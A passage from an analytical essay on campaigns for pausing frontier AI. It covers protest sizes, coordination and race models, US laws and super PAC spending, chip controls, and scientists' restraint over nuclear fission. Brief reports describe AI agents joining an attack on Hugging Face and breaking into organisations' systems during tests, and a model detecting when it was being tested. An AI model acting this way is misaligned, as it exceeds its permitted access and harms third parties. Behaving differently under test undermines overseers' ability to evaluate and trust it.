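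A march in London on 28 February 2026 was larger. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the biggest protest yet to focus on AI. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports about 300 at the peak and cites a count of 500 over the whole day from Pull the Plug, the other main organiser. On Rethink Priorities' estimate, close to five million British adults in 2024 would have named AI as a likely cause of extinction. With 300 marchers, that is one for every 16,000 of those adults. Many marchers had also come for other reasons. The reporter met illustrators who feared for their livelihoods and people angry about water use, although the organisers were demanding that chief executives back a pause.

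Turnout had grown several times over in eight months, from a few dozen people at a protest outside Google DeepMind the previous summer. But some of the growth came from adding a second cause, because Pull the Plug, founded at the end of 2025 to campaign on AI's present harms, brought its own supporters.

Opposition to data centres shows that people will do much more when the harm is close and a local official can stop it. Seattle residents sent more than 96,000 emails to their city council, which adopted a moratorium, and more than 500 organisations in 47 states have joined a national coalition, according to ZNetwork. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, campaigners lost a council vote on a huge Meta data centre in December 2021. They then won the local elections and persuaded the Senate to block the sale of state land, and Meta gave up in July 2022. Blocking a data centre doesn't secure frontier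 restraint, however, because a company that loses one site can train the same model at another.

People can also act as consumers. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42 per cent of people in Britain said they deliberately limit their use of AI. Most gave privacy and security as reasons. It's doubtful that their restraint slows the training of new models.

ControlAI's private briefings have produced more support per person informed than any of the public campaigns. Since the pilot described earlier, the number of British parliamentarians who publicly support ControlAI's position has passed 100, about 7 per cent of the two Houses. They come from all the main parties, which makes it harder for opponents to dismiss the cause as partisan. Yet PauseAI complained in February 2026 that the British government had produced no new legislation on AI safety, or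 even a consultation. As in the pilot, members risked little by declaring their support.

### When a warning starts a race

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argues that informing people about AI can make the danger worse. Campaigners want people to understand that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it carelessly could end in disaster. They start with AI's power because it is easier to grasp and the warning means little without it. Listeners who take in only the first point may decide that the right people, or the right country, must build powerful AI first. Karnofsky expects this reaction especially from governments, which are used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries. He says he has seen it happen several times but declines to give examples.

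Warnings about AI appear to have contributed to the founding of some leading laboratories. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which warned of extinction, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 that AI almost certainly couldn't be stopped, so somebody other than Google should build it first. In 2023 Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and one of the earliest to warn of disaster, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more attention to safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023, the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, compared the situation to people deeply worried about climate change having founded the three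 biggest oil companies.

These founders don't quite fit Karnofsky's account, because they understood the danger as well as the power. Months before writing to Musk, Altman had publicly called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He and the others expected someone less careful to build it first. As both payoff tables showed, a lab that expects its rivals to race does best by racing too, so a clearer explanation of the danger would probably not have changed their choice. The founders' stated motives also flatter them, and money and ambition would have pushed them toward the same choice.

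One reply from defenders of campaigning is that Google, Meta and the Chinese developers already had ample commercial or national reasons to build powerful AI, so the warnings may have affected who leads the race more than whether there is one. This only partly answers the criticism, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT sped up its competitors.

Another answer to Karnofsky's objection is that the audience has changed. Bostrom's early readers included a few people with enough money and connections to start a laboratory. Ordinary voters who learn that AI is powerful can't do that, although they can support a government that wants to win the AI race. The objection therefore counts most against versions of the critical-mass argument that aim at experts and decision-makers.

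Karnofsky disagrees with people who think that raising awareness of AI has done more harm than good so far. He wants campaigners to explain how an AI system could come to deceive and overpower the people who made it. Someone who understands this knows that winning the race to build AI could be as dangerous as losing it. Reaching this second level of being informed takes far longer than a slogan allows, and hardly anyone measures whether people have reached it.

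### Campaigns or events

Some AI policy researchers use the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which the relevant people are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible. The term applies whether the concern comes from an accident, a film or a steady run of impressive models, and whether it develops suddenly or gradually. Different groups can reach this point at different times. An agreement between laboratories might need only their leaders to be concerned, while a national law would need politicians and perhaps voters to be.

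The Observatory's series shows little effect from campaigns in 2023. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, but the share of people who named AI rose by only 3 points, well within the margin of error. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al.) found that internet searches for "AI extinction" also stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, then rose as the press covered suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. People can take in a warning without searching for it, so the search data understate what the letters achieved, but the contrast with the response to the suicides is large.

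The biggest recorded rise came between December 2025 and the summer of 2026. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. The Observatory exists to raise awareness and so had reason to credit campaigning, but it suggests that faster progress in AI, this "rogue AI summer" and its media coverage may have caused the rise.

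The timing is uncertain because the Observatory ran no survey between December and the summer, so the share might already have reached 30 per cent before July. Campaigning may also have shaped how people understood the news. Someone who has heard warnings about AI escaping control may see a break-in by software agents as the first confirmation of those warnings, while others may see it as ordinary hacking. Monthly surveys would at least show whether awareness jumps after incidents and whether it then falls back.

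Even a real risk awareness moment does not guarantee effective controls on AI. Governments may be unable to put controls in place fast enough, or alarmed leaders may decide that its benefits justify the danger. Countries that all want an agreement may still fail to reach one because none trusts the others to keep it.

### Party politics and violence

A cause can gain attention and lose half the electorate in the same year. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, blames this on some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024, who he says used quasi-religious language and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks the backlash was inevitable, and writes that by 2025 and 2026 the opportunities of AI, not its risks, were driving many political decisions. Tone is only one possible cause of that shift, since the United States also changed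 its government in January 2025 and investment in AI grew enormously. Stricter limits would also bind Amodei's company, which is another reason to treat his account with some care.

Opposition to AI has so far come from both Republicans and Democrats. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes nearly 200 activists from both parties who gathered in Virginia to oppose data centres. In a Gallup poll that ZNetwork cites, 71 per cent of Americans, including most supporters of both parties, opposed having a data centre built in their area. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, both signed the superintelligence letter of October 2025. The matching game with the candidates' pictures suggests that opposition could quickly become partisan if one party adopted the cause.

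Violence also threatens wider support. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI and most people in AI safety condemned the attack, but Transformer reports that many people outside the field celebrated it on Reddit and Instagram. These commenters are self-selected, so their comments don't show that the attack won anyone over.

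Experiments on other movements have had mixed results. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, found that extreme protest, such as blocking roads or damaging property, reduced support for the movement because observers identified less with the protesters. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, found that a group with radical tactics made a moderate group in the same movement more popular, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Neither team studied an attempt to burn down someone's home. Moderates also benefit only if the public can tell the two groups apart, which is harder when a suspect has spent time on the moderates' server.

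## Whose decisions have to change

A campaign that wins over nine-tenths of the people it needs may have achieved almost everything or almost nothing, depending on how their choices combine. Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished three cases in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. In the table, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are people's individual efforts towards something they all share, and *X* is how much of it they end up with.

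| What counts | Formula | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … | Donations to a legal fund | Enough people, whoever they are |
| Least effort (weakest link) | *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) | A sea wall that each landowner builds across their own plot | Everyone |
| Greatest effort (best shot) | *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) | Rival laboratories looking for the same vaccine | One |

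A voluntary halt to frontier AI belongs to the least-effort case, because one capable holdout can defeat it. A slowdown by the leader alone still gains some time, but only until the runner-up catches up. That time can help safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if AI progress doubles in speed, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, and so get less safety research out of it.

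Hirshleifer was fairly hopeful about weakest links. People usually contribute too little to shared goods, but he showed that the shortfall should be smaller in this case, since a landowner who skimps on the wall floods their own house too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in the laboratory that people free ride least when the smallest contribution determines the outcome and most when the largest does.

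The comparison with AI fails in one respect, because a landowner who leaves a gap in the wall gains only the money saved, whereas a developer who carries on alone may gain an entire market. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* treats "mutual restraint" in a separate chapter from weakest links. The distinction matters because a country whose neighbours had all eliminated smallpox still wanted to eliminate its own cases, but a country whose rivals have stopped developing a weapon may want that weapon more. The two payoff tables for conditional pledges differed in the same way.

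### Ten developers

If each of ten developers independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

| Chance that each developer holds back | All of 3 | All of 5 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

If these chances are for a single year, even ten developers who are each 99 per cent likely to hold back have only about a 60 per cent chance of all holding back for five years.

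Good intentions would not remove the problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each launch a project that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good, but each has to estimate whether the project would do good or harm. If any one of them can launch it, the decision falls in practice to whoever has the most favourable estimate, and that person is likely to have overestimated. The authors call this the unilateralist's curse. If each person has a chance *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a beneficial one, then the chance that at least one of *N* people launches it is

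1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In their example the project's true value is −1, and each person's estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone has a 16 per cent chance of going ahead by mistake. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 per cent in a group of four and 82 per cent in a group of ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI development, where the least cautious developer could determine the outcome for everyone. Commercial motives would make matters worse than in the example, because they give each developer a reason to hope that a favourable estimate is right.

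By the same formula, if better evidence halved the typical error, each developer's chance of a mistake would fall from 16 to about 2 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the ten goes ahead would fall from 82 to 21 per cent, even if the average estimate stayed the same. Campaigners could therefore do a great deal of good by informing the people who build AI if those people honestly misjudge the danger, but much less if they understand it and expect to profit anyway.

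The curse can also prevent a pause. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it applies equally when any one member of a group can spoil a project, as when every signatory must ratify a treaty before it takes effect. If a joint pause would be worth +1 and the ten developers make errors of the same size, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one wrongly judges the pause harmful and refuses to join.

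Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should defer to the group, for example by holding a majority vote among those able to act. Failing that, each should consider what being the only one in favour would imply, and demand stronger evidence the more people could have acted but haven't. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support such deference. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded much of this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. But they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection has less force where an action is irreversible, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

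### Developers watch one another

Multiplying the ten chances together assumes that each developer decides independently. If developers respond to one another, the same average willingness to hold back can lead to very different results. In every row below, each developer holds back nine times in ten on average.

| How the ten decisions are related | Chance that all ten hold back |
|---|---|
| One developer always takes the opening that the other nine leave | 0% |
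| They decide independently | 35% |
| Nine times in ten, shared evidence makes each 99% likely to hold back; otherwise each is 9% likely to | 81% |
| All ten always do the same thing | 90% |

So the 35 per cent figure could be much too low or much too high. A campaign might gain more by linking developers' decisions than by making each developer slightly more willing. Raising each developer's probability from 90 to 91 per cent would lift the figure only to 39 per cent if their decisions were independent.

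Developers respond to one another, sometimes in ways that make development less safe. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found the same tendency in a race game. Players' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on what the opponent had just done, and players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The players were not running companies, but the result suggests that one careless developer can make others careless.

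*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that shows how this could work even among developers who choose sensibly. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster.

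In the harshest version, the teams know one another's capabilities and each regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because at any higher level the runner-up could win by taking fewer precautions. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams. The average chance of avoiding disaster is therefore 33 per cent with two teams, 17 per cent with five and 9 per cent with ten. These figures are based on invented capabilities, but they give a reason to worry about each new entrant, even one that never wins.

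Teams in that model run a single race and cannot agree to stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government telling them to. In its model, safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading AI is ahead of them. A firm can pause on its own, relying on its rival's interest in avoiding disaster. The prospect of everyone returning to racing can also keep firms at a safe pace.

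This works only under certain conditions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises Fudenberg and Koh's findings on a race of this kind between two firms. The firms can go on racing forever when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high enough. Hidden capabilities make a safe pace harder to sustain. If firms respond to the risk they believe in, convincing their leaders that it is high could change what the firms do. Versions of the critical-mass argument that target insiders rest on this hope. But two firms can watch each other more easily than ten can, and a firm that expects the disaster to fall mainly on other people has less reason to stop.

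### What a law changes

A law binds the developer who refuses, so a country's legislature can impose a halt that its developers would never agree on unanimously. In the United States Senate most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by prolonging debate. Suppose senators decided independently:

| Chance that each senator supports the bill | Chance of at least 60 votes |
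|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 70% | 99% |

A bill can pass the Senate even if forty senators oppose it. The voting rule also creates the sharp threshold that premise 1 calls for, and campaigners know in advance where it is. In practice senators follow their parties, so the outcome usually depends on a few members near the middle. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats a 56–44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill backed by every Democrat would still need four Republican senators to pass. To override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

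What the law says matters as much as whether it passes. Rodriguez compares two designs. One sets checkpoints. If a company's model reaches a dangerous level of ability, the company must prove it can control the model before making it more powerful. This delays development only as long as necessary, but it relies on safety tests, and about half the time OpenAI's Astra model detected that researchers were testing it. The other design limits the computing power a company may use to train a model. Inspectors could measure that more easily, but engineers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount.

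A poorly targeted law can also do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, the companies that create general-purpose AI, and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. Weak rules for the specialists alone can reduce safety, presumably because the creators then leave safety to the specialists. Stronger standards for both groups can make both better off than they would be without regulation, because each can invest in safety knowing the other must too.

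Bostrom and colleagues warn that if everyone defers to their own national law, the same problem arises between countries, and the country with the highest opinion of the project is the most likely to allow it. An American law would cover several of the leading developers at once, which would leave fewer decisions for a treaty to coordinate, but a Chinese developer could still continue.

### Chips and open models

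PauseAI's second route to a halt, a stop at Nvidia, TSMC or ASML, relies on the idea that control over computer chips might avoid the need for unanimity among countries. Nvidia has a few competitors in chip design, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of their chips too, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If one firm refused to supply its part, or one government forced it to refuse, that could achieve much of what would otherwise take ten developers acting together. This moves restraint from Hirshleifer's least-effort case towards his greatest-effort case. The effect would be slow because developers would keep the chips they already own, and a long stoppage would encourage China to build its own supply chain.

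Governments have used this power mainly to decide who gets the chips, but inconsistently. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad until the department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026.

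Members of both parties in Congress now want tighter export controls, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Tighter controls could reduce the number of frontier developers that would have to agree to a halt, but they would not slow American companies. They might not even give a leading American developer the safety margin that a lead provides in the race model, because its closest rival is often another American company.

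Few organisations can train a frontier model, but many more can run one if its developer makes it open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. This estimate is based on benchmark scores and may understate the gap in practical use. Still, if the leading companies paused for a year, the makers of open-weight models could catch up unless they also paused or had relied on copying the leaders. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so any limit on these models has to take effect before release.

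### Whether public opinion becomes law

All these controls depend on governments, and campaigns that inform the public assume that governments respond to voters. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known test of this in 2014. They took 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. They compared the results with the preferences of people on middle incomes, people near the top tenth of incomes, and organised interest groups.

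The preferences of people on middle incomes had almost no effect on policy once those of the affluent and of interest groups were also taken into account. When one in five of the affluent favoured a change, the government adopted it about 18 per cent of the time. When four in five favoured it, the government adopted it about 45 per cent of the time. Interest groups, especially those representing business, also had substantial influence. Delay was the most common result for everyone, and even changes that four-fifths of the public supported went through less than half the time.

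Critics argue that the study makes ordinary voters look weaker than they are. Affluent and middle-income people wanted the same thing on about nine in ten questions, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien looked at the 185 cases in which majorities of the two groups disagreed, and found that the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle-income group 47 per cent. Peter Enns added that when the groups agree, policy matches what middle-income voters want, whichever group is causing it. Gilens and Page answered that people who get what they want only because the rich want it too have no influence of their own.

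For a campaign on AI, the bias towards doing nothing may matter more than this dispute. AI development continues unless somebody stops it, so the campaign has to change the law, while its opponents only have to prevent a change. The data also end in 2002 and cover every kind of policy, from taxes to abortion. Organised groups probably find it easier to get their way on a subject that most voters barely think about than on one that decides elections.

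### American laws and campaign money, 2025–26

AI seems to have moved from the first kind of subject towards the second. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

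State legislatures have responded most. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most had nothing to do with frontier models. One exception is California's 2025 law, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the trade group had asked him to veto it. None of these laws limits how capable a model may be.

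Other state efforts have failed or shrunk. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a civil liberties group complains that the new version drops important testing requirements. In Utah, a Republican bill on safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee with no votes against it. The White House then called it "unfixable" in a letter, and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a sitting senator of his own party with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

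At the start of December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Much of the industry wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order, with a task force to challenge their laws in court. So far the difficulty of passing legislation has kept Congress from either banning state AI laws or imposing federal rules on the companies.

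The leading proposal in the House, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, announced a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to it. The rewrite would also require companies to disclose and audit work in which AI helps build its successors. That would give the government more information about the fastest route to more powerful AI, but would not stop companies from taking it.

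Both sides of the argument over regulation spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. NDTV Profit gives these figures:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei |
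| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The success rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The clearest contest between the groups was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, was a candidate. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future contributed $8 million towards defeating him. But the industry's victory also mobilised supporters of regulation, and Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees.

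By the autumn, association with the industry had become a liability. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reports that the super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Democrats who won in Texas and Ohio partly by drawing on unease about data centres. Even some winners the industry had backed broke with it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

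This is better evidence that voters can influence politicians on AI than any survey of public concern. It is less clear that voters can get them to restrain AI development. Some of the money supporting regulation comes from a frontier developer, which may want rules that fall well short of a halt, and many voters were thinking of a data centre near their home. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman also reminded his opponents that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

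The companies and the Trump administration have an agreement instead of a law. On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes layers of control that include monitoring models during training, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and outside auditors. The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to convene an independent board committee by then to review its compliance.

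The accord could make developers' decisions less independent, since auditors at all six companies would be looking for similar dangers at the same time. But it doesn't commit any company to slow down when an auditor finds a danger, and a company that ignores the danger breaks no law. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which applies its model of racing to the accord, separates three pressures on developers: they value the present over the future, they don't bear all the harm a disaster would cause, and they want to beat their rivals. Audits might make the danger harder to ignore, but they don't reduce the prize for finishing first.

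## Scientists who tried to restrain their own fields

Scientists have several times tried to hold back dangerous work in their own fields, and people who want to restrain AI cite these attempts as precedents. They often cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a study by Katja Grace that examined whether the usual story about Asilomar was true and what it might teach people worried about AI.

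A past case supports the critical-mass argument only if someone can answer five questions about it:

- Who knew about the danger?
- What did they ask people to give up?
- What happened next?
- What would probably have happened if they had kept quiet?
- Did the result depend on conditions that AI development lacks?

Documents often show who knew, what they asked for and what followed. What would have happened without their efforts is a matter of judgement, because a project that ends soon after scientists protest may have ended because of its cost or a technical failure.

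### Why a list of successes misleads

Suppose societies could have built 100 dangerous technologies, and they built 80 and held back from 20. Suppose also that scientists had campaigned against half of each group. Societies would have held back from 10 of the 50 technologies that scientists campaigned against and 10 of the 50 that they didn't, so the campaigns achieved nothing in this example. But somebody who studied only the 20 would find ten campaigns followed by restraint, and could write a convincing history of each.

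The legal scholar Matthijs Maas worries about the opposite error. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they didn't, so they underestimate how often restraint happens. His examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases. If historians had overlooked 50 unbuilt technologies in the example above, the true rate of restraint would be 70 in 150, or 47 per cent, instead of 20 per cent. That would be encouraging, but we couldn't conclude anything about campaigns without knowing how many of the 50 had faced one.

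In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, Maas warns that many of the cases still need checking, and he stops short of recommending restraint for AI. The motives he lists vary widely. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, although the poor batteries of the time seem at least as likely an explanation. He finds that concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure drove the decision in only a few cases. He also names features that seem to have helped states stop on their own: a long development period with uncertain benefits and nothing to sell in the meantime, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. He thinks AI lacks these features or has them only weakly.

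AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others, so it leaves out projects dropped only because they cost too much. It includes no cases in which people gave in to the temptation, so it can help explain how restraint works but can't show how often it works.

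Of the three cases AI Impacts has investigated in detail, geoengineering comes closest to scientists restraining their own field. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa puts the possible benefits of cooling the planet at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have still blocked most of the research. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

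Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone was really tempted to cool the planet. A country that did so would pay the full cost and share the benefit with everyone else, whereas AI companies expect to keep much of the value they create. He also doubts that a taboo could work in a field to which many people have already committed their careers.

The two collections classify some technologies differently. Maas includes Excalibur, a proposed X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, among projects that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists it separately from the resisted temptations, among cases the group has not investigated.

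Choosing cases where scientists tried to restrain their own fields, whether or not they succeeded, reduces the bias. The four cases below meet that standard, but all are famous, and attempts that had no effect may never have been recorded.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–1945

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and feared the consequences from the start. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his response from private papers and interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

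News that uranium atoms can split reached New York in January 1939. Leo Szilard pleaded for secrecy, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative. Given the same information, Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

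By mid-March, experiments at Columbia and in Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris had shown that uranium releases neutrons when it splits, but not yet whether it releases enough for a chain reaction. Szilard and his friends offered Joliot what amounted to a conditional pledge. In a telegram of 31 March, they told his group that the American authors had agreed to delay publication and asked whether he would too. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would postpone printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately.

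Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. The main thing the plan still lacked was French agreement, which Joliot refused to give.

Joliot refused to join Szilard's secrecy pact even though his group feared Hitler as much as Szilard's did and understood what a chain reaction might do. He believed in open science and expected nuclear power long before any bomb. He feared that rivals would publish first and that his laboratory would then struggle to raise money for developing nuclear power. He also expected private copies of papers to leak to Germany. Above all, he could hardly believe that everyone would keep to the pact. Szilard had promised in February to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy, and then sent nothing for weeks. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did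 and didn't mention secrecy. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had proposed it.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom, which was somewhat too high. The article prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Weart judges that Szilard had come "within an inch of success". That may be generous, since scientists in Berlin had discovered fission and secrecy might have gained only some months.

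Self-censorship worked a year later, when Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but their senior colleague George Pegram sided with Szilard. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and abandoned it for a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the American government's account of its atomic bomb project, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary.

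Ernest Lawrence, who ran the main laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. German troops were then defeating France, and that seems to have changed more minds than Szilard's arguments had. It also helped that Breit had only a few editors to persuade. The physicists' success is good evidence that scientists can keep a secret. But they were hiding results from an enemy, and many of them went on to build the bomb, so it is poor evidence that scientists will give up a technology.

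Szilard also helped to start the American bomb programme. According to *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016), he wrote the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein encouraged the United States to begin work on an atomic bomb. Smyth's figures suggest that this warning did less to start a race than it might seem. President Roosevelt set up a committee, which received its first $6,000 in February 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved uranium projects worth about $300,000, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

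The large programme followed in December 1941, after British and American scientists had separately reported that a bomb looked feasible. Those reports would probably have reached Roosevelt without Einstein's letter. However, the British work had begun partly in response to the article Szilard had tried to stop. George Thomson, who sent the British report to Washington, had warned his government and started experiments after reading that article.

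Organised dissent came only in 1945, after Germany had surrendered and the project had cost about $2 billion. In June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, warned of a nuclear arms race and urged demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before any attack on Japan. A panel of four leading physicists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. On 17 July, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms. The petition did not reach him before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

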